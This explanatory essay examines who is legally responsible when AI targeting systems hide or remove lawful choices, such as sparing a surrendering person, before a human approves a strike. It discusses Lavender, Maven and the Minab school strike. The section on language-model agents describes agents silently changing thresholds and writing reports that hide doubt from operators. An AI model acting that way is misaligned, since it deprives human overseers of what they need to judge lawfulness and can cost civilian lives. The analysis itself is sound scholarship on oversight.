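# Who is responsible when an AI targeting system removes a lawful choice before the human operator acts

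## What does it mean for a targeting system to remove a choice before the operator acts?

Armed forces increasingly use software to help choose whom and what to attack. The software sorts data from cameras, phones and radar, labels and ranks people and vehicles, and presents the result to an operator, who approves or rejects the strike. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, requires operators and those who plan and order attacks to take certain steps before attacking, such as checking that a target is what it seems to be and sparing anyone who has surrendered. A system can make one of these steps impossible, or hide the reason for taking it, before the operator acts. If an unlawful death follows, it is not obvious whether responsibility lies with the operator, the commander, the people who designed and supplied the system, or the State whose forces used it.

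*Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, a working paper by Giovanni Nardacci (2026), gives the case of a surveillance drone flying over a crowded city. Its software flags hostile actors so that a human can authorise an attack. The software has no category for surrender, so it ignores raised hands, a dropped weapon or a man who has stopped moving. When a fighter gives up and raises his hands, the software labels him "still present in threat zone". The operator receives the label with no sign that the man may have surrendered, relies on it and approves the strike. In Nardacci's words, the design "foreclosed a compliance-relevant decision pathway before the human operator was engaged".

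Nardacci invented this case, and he states in his methodological note that it describes no existing system. He also has a cause to advance, as the founder of the Human Flag Association, a Swiss-based initiative that promotes protection standards for military AI. The scenario is therefore not evidence of how often such things happen. It is useful because it isolates one kind of failure, in which nobody disobeys an order and no component breaks. Nardacci does not call the strike a violation, because that would depend on facts he has left out, such as whether the operator could see the man's hands.

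### The targeting chain and the machines in it

A targeting chain is the sequence of steps from collecting data on a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Military doctrines divide the chain in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several of these versions into four phases. First, commanders set the goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and pick suitable weapons. In the third phase, the mission, forces find the person or object and attack. Afterwards, someone assesses what the attack achieved. The phases overlap and feed back into one another, so a decision to use force during the mission may have begun weeks earlier, when staff put a name on a list.

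Nardacci's drone carries a decision support system, software that gives people information, predictions or recommendations but leaves the formal decision to them. Such a system may only filter and flag information, or it may also forecast where enemy troops will move, or recommend a target or a course of action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, shows how much these functions differ in observations published with *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. One output identifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Another identifies the vehicle, with 85% confidence, as a threatening enemy battle tank and recommends hitting it with long-range artillery. The second output combines several judgements that different people used to make one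 after another.

These systems are used in most stages of the targeting process. According to Blanchard and Bruun, armed forces reportedly use them to generate target lists, by comparing people's daily habits with those of known suspects, and to track people already on a list. They can also help assess damage after a strike. Using them to set a campaign's overall goals is still more of an aspiration.

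An autonomous weapon performs fewer steps of the targeting chain than a decision support system, but once activated it identifies, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. People decide in advance what type of target it may attack, in what area and for how long, and the weapon applies that decision to a particular tank or person. With a decision support system, a human still decides whether to attack each target. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake in a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The legal concern with an autonomous weapon is that whoever launches it must judge the attack beforehand, and events may make that judgement out of date. With a decision support system, the concern is that the user judges at the time, but from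 material the software has already selected.

A human is "in the loop" when the system can deliver force only on a human command. Sensors find and track a possible target, and the operator approves or denies the attack. A human is "on the loop" when the system can attack without asking, while a person supervises and can override it. The attack then goes ahead unless the person intervenes. The same hardware can work both ways. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself.

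Diplomats have focused mostly on autonomous weapons, working through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms. A draft by the treaty's expert group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the parameters of the target. In September 2026 the treaty's 128 member States agreed on a non-binding text, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The text characterises these weapons, but the final version dropped its references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). A review conference in November gave the experts two more years to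 develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as the Turkish news outlet Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nardacci's drone falls outside the draft's characterisation because a human approves the strike, even though the decision that mattered most in his scenario was a design decision.

Human approval can be a weak safeguard. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to let its language models serve in fully autonomous weapons, which put it in dispute with the US Department of Defense. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, the legal scholar Rosa Villar objects that this position treats an authorising human as the main safeguard. She separates control, the ability to step in, from judgement, the ability to weigh the circumstances and decide whether a target is lawful. A system that displays what its sensors gathered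 leaves room for judgement, but one that generates finished target profiles filters out the context first and gives the operator something ready to approve. Holland Michel makes a similar point in the ICRC report: with a sufficiently complex system, the human decides only whether to trust the machine. Villar concludes that operators who work from generated profiles cannot exercise due care at all. That seems too strong as a general claim, since some systems and procedures might let an operator call up the underlying imagery or ask an analyst in time.

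### The choices the law expects someone to have

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. In plain words, someone in the targeting chain must be able to:

- verify that the target is a lawful one (Article 57);
- treat doubt about a person, or about an object that normally serves civilians, as a reason for protection (Articles 50 and 52);
- spare anyone who is hors de combat, which means out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness (Article 41);
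- cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful (Article 57).

These duties fall on people, and how much checking the duties require depends on what is feasible at the time. According to the ICRC, planners and commanders may use computer analysis and must consider the information available to them, but no one can transfer the legal determination to a program. To carry out each duty on the list, a person needs the power to act and a way of learning that there is a reason to act. The operator of Nardacci's drone had the power, since a control for refusing the strike was presumably within reach the whole time.

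### A foreclosed choice and a bad one

A foreclosed choice is an option relevant to legal compliance (to verify, wait, refuse or spare) that the system or the process around it has removed or hidden before the operator acts. An interface might remove an option by letting the operator approve or reject a target but not send it back for a second look. A procedure might remove the same option by allowing too few seconds to use it. In the drone scenario, the option is hidden because the operator could spare the man but has no indication that the man is someone to spare.

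Suppose the designers had included a surrender category. The screen shows the warning "possible surrender" next to clear video of the raised hands. The operator reads the warning, watches the video and approves the strike anyway, out of anger or because the shift is nearly over. The man still dies, but the operator had the choice and made it badly, so there is no need to look for an engineer to blame.

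The sensible test of whether an operator had a choice is what a careful operator could have found out with the same screen, procedures and time. If one more click would have brought up the video, and the operator had time for it, the operator could have verified the target and neglected to. The lack of a prompt on the screen should not excuse this, because operators would then have little reason to look hard at anything. But a working "reject" button is not enough to make the original case the same, because an operator with no video to bring up could only refuse at random.

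A choice counts as removed, in the sense used here, only if an earlier human decision about the system or the process took it away. Soldiers have always acted on partial information, and a smoke cloud that hides a surrendering man does not meet this test. Blanchard and Bruun point out that decision support systems exist to give a reduced picture of the battlefield, and that harm may therefore result from a design choice with no human error or technical fault. Because every such system hides most of the information it holds, an omission becomes a legal concern only when the law requires a person to weigh what was left out.

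The outcome of a strike does not determine whether the operator had a choice. If the man in the scenario had kept fighting, his death would have raised no question under Article 41, but the operator would have been no more able to spare him. Holland Michel imagines a series of strikes, all recommended by a targeting system, in which no civilian dies. He argues that if nobody in the chain of command understands the system and everyone trusts it because of its record, the record alone cannot show that the people involved met their legal obligations.

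### Why machines struggle to recognise surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, explains why adding a surrender category to the drone's software may not be a small repair. He was writing about the ethics of autonomous weapons, but most of his argument applies to any classifier that has to recognize a surrender.

He first argues that some military objects, such as submarines and radar stations, are comparatively easy for a machine to find because they have distinctive features. Even enemy troops might be detectable, for example as a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Surrender is harder to recognise because the machine has to identify what people are doing as well as what they are. It must detect, perhaps through smoke and in poor light, that they have dropped their weapons, left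 cover and put up their hands.

The gestures also vary between countries and types of unit, so a list of poses is not enough to identify surrender. For Sparrow, recognising surrender means recognising that a person intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intends to signal this, and intends the signal to be so plain that missing it would be negligent. Feigning surrender to gain an advantage is perfidy, a serious breach of the law of war. A machine that cannot tell real surrender from false would be easy to exploit, because troops could raise their hands whenever it came near and pick up their rifles once it had gone. Nardacci accepts the difficulty and adds a trade-off familiar from machine learning, which is that a classifier tuned to avoid false alarms will miss more real surrenders.

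Sparrow expected surrender recognition to stay difficult for "perhaps the next several decades". The part of that forecast based on computer vision deserves little weight now, after more than ten years of rapid progress. The problem of feigned intention is still a stronger reason to expect difficulty, since people also misjudge when intentions are feigned. Nardacci does not claim that anyone has solved surrender recognition.

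Sparrow offers three standards for how well a machine must recognize surrender, without choosing between them. It might have to match what soldiers actually achieve in the field, including their carelessness, match soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or come close to perfection, since a surrendered person has a right to complete protection and machines have no obvious ceiling on their performance. He had in mind weapons that attack on their own. A decision support system can arguably be less accurate, because its surrender flag only has to prompt the operator to check whether someone is surrendering. However, frequent false alarms would slow every engagement, and operators might learn to ignore them.

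Sparrow also considers requiring the machine to ask a human before it attacks, but he finds two difficulties. Unless it asks before every attack, it will not ask when it has failed to detect a surrender. Asking also takes time and a working communications link, which autonomous weapons let armed forces do without. Neither difficulty arises in Nardacci's scenario. The system asks and the link works, but the man dies anyway because the request omits the one fact that would have changed the operator's answer. Human approval can correct the machine's error only if the human has access to the information the machine missed.

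### Where the missing fact was

Nardacci doesn't say whether the operator had live video or what the drone's sensors recorded, so the scenario could describe three different cases, each of which would lead an inquiry to different people. Unless it distinguishes between them, an inquiry may blame whoever pressed the button. In the ICRC report, Holland Michel warns that individual users could bear full responsibility for failures they were in no position to judge. He also warns that a single error running through the whole chain could spread responsibility among so many people that each can plausibly deny it.

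Suppose first that the raised hands were a shown fact, meaning that the operator's screen displayed them. They were visible in a video window beside the label, but the operator read the label and did not watch the video. The inquiry starts with the operator, who had the means to spare the man, and must first establish what the operator looked at and for how long. It may not end there. People tend to follow a machine's output even when contrary information is in front of them, which is known as automation bias, and a small, blurred window next to a bold label makes that more likely. A commander who allowed four seconds per target would also have to explain that limit.

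In another version, the camera recorded the raised hands and the system stored the images, but the operator saw only an icon on a map and the words "still present in threat zone". The operator could not have discovered the surrender by studying the screen more carefully. The question of responsibility therefore shifts to the people who decided what the classifier would look for and what the screen would display, and to the officials who accepted the design. Nardacci's second invented scenario is of this type. A system ranks targets for artillery, an officer short of time approves one, and a later review finds that the sensor data already contained signs that the people there had stopped fighting. The designers had not built the system to process or flag such signs. In both cases the system held only pixels and signals that nobody had interpreted, but this makes little difference to who is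 responsible, because somebody had decided, or failed to consider, what the system should extract from them.

Finally, the drone may never have recorded the man's hands. Perhaps its thermal sensor was too coarse to resolve a person's arms, or it made a single pass and turned away before he gave up, and the strike went ahead minutes later on the old label. A better screen would not have helped, because there was no more data to show. The people to question are those who decided what to collect and when to stop looking, usually the commander and the staff who planned the mission. They would need to explain why one pass was enough, why nobody looked again before the weapon was released, and whether another aircraft was available. If the sensor could never have done the job, the person to question is whoever chose it for missions over a populated city. But if no sensor within reach could have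 resolved the man's hands, and waiting was not feasible, then nobody removed the choice, and the missing fact was part of the ordinary uncertainty of war.

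## How does a choice drop out of a targeting chain?

The choice to verify, wait, refuse or spare can disappear at several points between data collection and final approval. Designers may leave a category out of a classifier, as in Nardacci's drone scenario, or set a threshold that turns a doubtful score into a firm label. A database may supply a label that is years out of date. Ranking may keep some candidates or alternatives off the screen, and the interface may let the operator only approve or reject. The pace may leave no time to check, or commanders may have cut the verification step.

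The public evidence for these routes is uneven. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviewed reported uses of such systems in Gaza, in Ukraine and by the American armed forces, and warned that it is difficult to identify a system's part in a particular use of force without privileged access. The most detailed accounts concern three Israeli systems, and the Israeli military rejects much of what those accounts allege.

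### The Gaza systems and the dispute about them

According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, the Lavender software scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) picks out buildings and other structures. Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people the military has already marked and alerts officers when they enter a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military uses a tool with this last function, but could not document when and where Israeli forces used any of the three.

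About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, the officers said, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day.

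At its peak the system had marked 37,000 people. Applying the 10 per cent error rate gives 3,700, but this is not a count of civilians killed. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and the error rate came from one sample, which was checked for affiliation with Hamas and not for whether each person was a lawful target.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gives a very different account. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to examine. According to the IDF, neither may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must examine the target independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the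 civilian harm expected from the attack. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify what they said. But the military's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch examined. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rates people by their suspected links to militant groups. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The military has also changed how it describes Gospel. In November 2023 its spokesperson credited the system with helping "to produce targets at a fast pace", but the military now says Gospel cannot generate targets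 on its own.

The dispute over how officers checked targets is harder to settle. Much of the IDF's statement describes what its procedures require, and officers could habitually spend only 20 seconds on a target even if the rules require an independent examination. But the IDF also told +972 that it examines each target individually, which directly contradicts the officers. The officers' accounts are detailed, but without records from the targeting rooms they remain contested.

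### Labels that hide doubt

A classifier can only sort people into the categories its designers gave it. The method in the Unit 8200 presentation, called positive-unlabelled learning, starts with a set of known or suspected militants and a much larger set of people whose status is unconfirmed. The algorithm identifies characteristics of the first group and searches for them in the second. It has no confirmed examples of civil defence workers or militants' brothers to learn from. +972 Magazine's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. One source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". An officer who received such a name saw a suspected militant, with no sign that the person might belong to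 another group.

A score from 1 to 100 conveys some doubt, but a threshold removes it. Officers decided how high a score had to be before Lavender marked someone as a target, and B. said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. A person could go from unmarked to marked overnight without doing anything. An operator who sees only the resulting list cannot tell someone who barely passed the threshold from someone who scored far above it. Lowering the threshold probably also made the 90% figure out of date, since the list would then include people who resembled known militants less closely.

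Thresholds can also replace a judgement about civilian deaths. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation of Gospel, reported that each target file estimated how many civilians an attack would kill. A source said that a directive known as "Collateral Damage 5" allowed officers to strike every target whose estimate was five or fewer. If that is accurate, the directive removed the step at which someone would ask whether a particular attack justified the expected civilian deaths. The IDF denies approving strikes by category.

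Other labels were correct at first but went out of date. According to officers interviewed by +972, Lavender marked people whose phones had once belonged to a Hamas operative, because the label stayed with the phone. B. said most of its mistakes arose when a target gave his phone to his son, his older brother or someone else. Human Rights Watch found another possible case in source code that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake. The code contained population figures for each block of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census, and data that seemed to come from systems for tracking evacuation and projecting civilian harm. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the military used these figures. If officers relied on them, they would have seen a number for each block but not how old it was. The age of target data is also an issue in the American strike on a school in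 Minab, Iran, in 2026.

### What Maven puts on the screen

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to label drone footage. The Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how it works. The software takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals, and its image-recognition algorithms detect and classify objects. On its map, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component recommends which aircraft or other platform should attack each target and with what munition.

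Maven has spread quickly. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, after the United States went to war with Iran. NATO has its own version, which *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes as the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting.

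When a system finds more candidates than people can examine, its ranking affects which ones they consider. Israel's former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that a target-generating system produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, where the army had once produced perhaps 50 a year. People ranked near the bottom of such a list are usually safer, but a better alternative may be ranked there too and go unseen. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between objectives offering a similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. An operator cannot make that comparison if the screen shows a weapons store beneath a block of flats but not the isolated depot that supplies it. Weapon recommendations can also omit a lawful choice, since a list of aircraft and bombs may not include waiting until the street is empty. An essay in War on the Rocks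 (2026) calls this a "triage trap", in which the workflow determines which options a commander sees. No public account shows Maven hiding a specific lawful alternative in this way, so for now the risk is inferred from how such systems work, not from a known case.

The interface also affects which choices remain. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* recounts a public demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief showed how a user moves a detected object into the targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click". The object then passes to a stage that generates courses of action. These clicks do not remove a choice if later users can still send the object back or open the imagery behind it. A Palantir representative gave the defence publication Janes a starker example, in which the software sends a target to an aircraft's fire control computer and the pilot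 only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot can refuse, but may have only the coordinates to judge by.

Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). That does not establish whether the people approving a target can also check it.

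### Pace and missing reviews

In 20 seconds, B. had time to hear whether a voice was male or female but not to read the intelligence on the person, and the officers said nobody expected them to read it. One source in the army's targets division described it as a factory with "no time to delve deep into the target", where staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

The 86-second figure in circulation for the American campaign in Iran is an average interval between strikes. The War on the Rocks essay calculates it by dividing a day by 1,000 strikes, the campaign's widely cited tempo. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* confirms that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The interval would equal the time per decision only if one person had made all the decisions in sequence that day. Many teams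 would have worked in parallel, and staff could have prepared targets long before the war. The pace also fell, as the Pentagon's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day.

Staffing figures may be a better guide to how much attention each target can get. Tom's Hardware reports that roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the output of the 2,000-person targeting cell used in the 2003 Iraq war. It also cites an official who said Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. If 20 people had to examine all of those, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Nobody has reported a cell working like that, and the saving in staff may come mostly from clerical work. But a force that produces as many targets with fewer people still has to find time to check them.

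A choice can also drop out when the check itself is removed. The Israeli army reportedly accepted Lavender's lists based on one sample, replacing a check on each person with an estimate for the whole list. A sample can show that about one name in ten is wrong, but not which ones. The remaining check, on the target's sex, caught an error only when the system had marked a woman, so a civilian man marked by mistake always passed it. One officer defended the practice, arguing that a junior militant did not justify the time and that the army had to accept the margin of error.

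A warning before an attack can also give the army time to review it. Sources told +972 that before earlier attacks on high-rise buildings, the army spent two or three hours getting residents out and used drone footage to check that they were leaving. During the 2023 war, the air force's chief of staff said that "roof knocking", a small initial strike to warn residents, was no longer in use "where there is an enemy". Where the army dropped the warning and the wait, it also lost a chance to see who was inside.

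In the United States, the Pentagon has closed its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and halved the staff of its office for operational testing, according to a Brennan Center report cited in the Tom's Hardware article, which SoylentNews reposted. Neither body approved individual strikes, so the cuts weaken scrutiny of systems and practices more than scrutiny of any one decision. The same article describes a change closer to the operator. The director of the agency that then ran Maven said that by June 2026 it would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". The analysts who used to write such reports could also have noticed when something looked wrong.

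### What language models and agents add

Large language models are already used in targeting. Reuters has reported that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude, and according to the War on the Rocks essay, Maven running Claude helped generate and prioritise targets in the Iran war. Neither account separates the language model's role from that of the rest of Maven.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines a further step, the use of agents. It defines an agent as a language model connected to tools such as databases and sensors. The agent breaks a goal into steps, carries them out, checks the results and repeats the process until it determines that the goal is met. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks armed forces will want agents for data fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. Older systems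 needed someone to specify in advance what to look for, such as an object crossing a perimeter. With an agent, a commander could say in plain language, midway through an operation, that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent could then search every camera feed for a scrap of blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

She identifies four features that make agents useful for this, and each could remove a choice:

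- *Initiative.* The agent decides when to consult another sensor, when it has enough evidence and when to ask a human.
- *Interpretation.* It reconciles material that conflicts, such as a drone image of four vehicles and an intercepted fuel request that implies a different number.
- *Goal-directed behaviour.* It turns an instruction into sub-goals and reorders them as events change, so it may end up pursuing something the commander did not quite mean.
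- *Dynamic memory.* It adjusts to what happened before. If shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent may accept a weaker match next time.

An agent like the one in the last example may change the threshold from one case to the next, and the operator may never learn that it did. With Lavender, by contrast, an officer reportedly changed the threshold and could in principle explain why.

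A model can also write up the case for a strike, and smooth prose can hide doubt much as a label does. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through of an attack, includes a text message that software translates as "launching soon", which triggers an emergency procedure. The analyst cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to trust the translation and has three minutes to review the rest of the evidence. The system then generates a report, and unit command quickly signs off. A commander reading such a report may not know that its most important words are uncertain. A model could also help by pointing out that two sources disagree when a tired analyst would have missed it. Whether the report hides doubt or shows it depends on what the designers ask the model to include.

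### Has judgement moved upstream?

Davidovic argues that people at the end of the chain may no longer be making the decision that counts. Data fusion and analysis largely determine which targets a force strikes. If an agent does that work, she says, the human who approves the strike is reasoning about a selection the agent has made. As a modest minimum, she proposes that human judgement must be part of the ordinary explanation of why the outcome happened. She compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out the suspect's video-supported alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but anyone asking why an innocent man was charged would look first at the officer's omission.

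She considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test an agent, but she replies that sub-goals and memory put too much distance between their intentions and any particular strike. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that the volume of material would force them to rely on another AI tool, and they would then be judging whether the agents were performing properly, not whether the target was lawful. The third is that a human still takes the final decision, which she answers with the example of the prosecutor. Dorsey and Bo (2025) similarly argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that the reported Israeli systems could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

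The prosecutor example is persuasive about unshown facts, but it does not show that the problem is new. A person withholds the alibi in that example, and human analysts have always selected what commanders see. Agents may make an omission harder to investigate, because an inquiry can question a police officer about what was left out, but an agent's choice may be hard to reconstruct and may differ between two cases that look alike.

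Human judgement does not have to disappear, however. Davidovic's own remedies include parts of the agent's control software that no language model interprets. Suppose designers write a fixed rule that the agent must attach any evidence contradicting its recommendation, such as an alibi. If the operator then sees the alibi, it is because the designers decided earlier that such evidence must be shown, and an inquiry can identify those designers.

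Her minimum standard also suggests a test. Operators' judgement helps to explain which strikes go ahead if they reject a fair share of an agent's recommendations for reasons specific to each case, but not if they approve nearly everything, good or bad. Near-automatic approval can happen without language-model agents, though they could make it worse. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and he was working from scores and lists, with no suggestion that such an agent was involved.

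It is not known how common the problem is. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how much armed forces use AI agents for data fusion, although the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### An invented example: 1,000 sites and 20 old labels

An example with invented numbers shows how much an upstream decision can matter. A targeting staff has 1,000 nominated sites, and 20 have outdated labels, perhaps because a barracks has become a clinic. When reviewers examine a site with an outdated label, they notice the error 80% of the time.

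If the reviewers check a random 10% of the sites, they will see an average of 2 of the 20 and catch 1.6. Suppose the designers make the system flag sites that rest on old data, and it flags 150, including 16 of the 20. Reviewers who check all the flagged sites will catch an average of 12.8.

| Sites checked | Outdated sites among them | Caught at 80% detection | Caught at 100% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
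| 100 at random | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 150 at random | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 100 of the 150 flagged | 10.7 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| All 150 flagged | 16 | 12.8 | 16 |

Part of the improvement comes from reviewers checking 150 sites instead of 100. But even if they check only 100, the flag raises the number of outdated sites they catch from 1.6 to 8.5. Perfect reviewers checking sites at random would catch only 2, while careless reviewers who noticed half the outdated sites would catch 8 if they checked everything flagged. The designers' choice of what to flag affects the result far more than the reviewers' diligence does.

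This depends on how well the flag picks out outdated sites. If only 2 of the 20 outdated sites were among the 150 flagged, reviewers would again catch only 1.6 on average, while doing 50% more work. Even the good flag is wrong about 134 of its 150 sites, and reviewers who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten may start to look less carefully. It also misses four outdated sites. Reviewers who check only flagged sites will never catch those four, and an operator may take the missing flag as a sign that the label is current, so it would be worth checking some unflagged sites at random too. The designers can build the flag only if the database records when someone last verified each site.

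## What went wrong in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American databases still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Nobody corrected that label as it passed through the whole targeting chain, including the Maven system.

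The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials involved in it who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times ran Bloomberg's reconstruction in September 2026 as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials said they could share only part of what they knew, and outsiders cannot yet check their account against the records.

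### A school with a military label

The school building once stood inside an IRGC naval base. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International dated the wall separating the school from the base to the same years. The school also had a website.

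An American analyst noticed the changes and wrote remarks about them in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Bloomberg first reported this in June. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database the United States uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database.

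The isolated remark reflected wider problems with the intelligence databases. The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the June report. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

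The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees that database, passed the site to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code that marked the school as a military target. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. They were supposed to check what they received. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are also expected to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that nobody yet knew why these steps had failed. The Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea and had not made Iran's navy a priority, which may have contributed.

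### From the database to the launch

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Planners entered the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The public record does not show whether the software or a planner ranked it there.

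Officials told Bloomberg that Maven let staff draw up lists of proposed targets in several minutes, a task that had taken hours in past conflicts. That figure covers preparing the lists, including judging how targets fitted the aims of the operation, but not any time spent verifying that a building matched its database entry. Those later checks were also under time pressure, because staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

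Several groups could still have stopped the strike. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all have a part in the process. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, investigators reviewed databases, targeting records and computer logs and found that the people involved remained highly confident that the site belonged to the IRGC. Each group may have taken the previous group's confidence as evidence, though the published accounts do not establish that.

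Two further checks may have taken place. The first is target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command asked for it. The second is a final review of the target list, which would normally have taken place 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something had looked odd, reviewers could have sent the site for a computer-vision check that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

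### How many people died

The United States has not confirmed a death toll. Iranian officials gave a toll of at least 175 in March, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites them as saying that more than 175 children and teachers were killed. Later Iranian figures are lower. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state report relaying Iran's Press TV, gave 168 dead in November, including 123 children aged 7 to 12. Livingstone had already reported at least 168 dead in March, citing both UN and Iranian officials.

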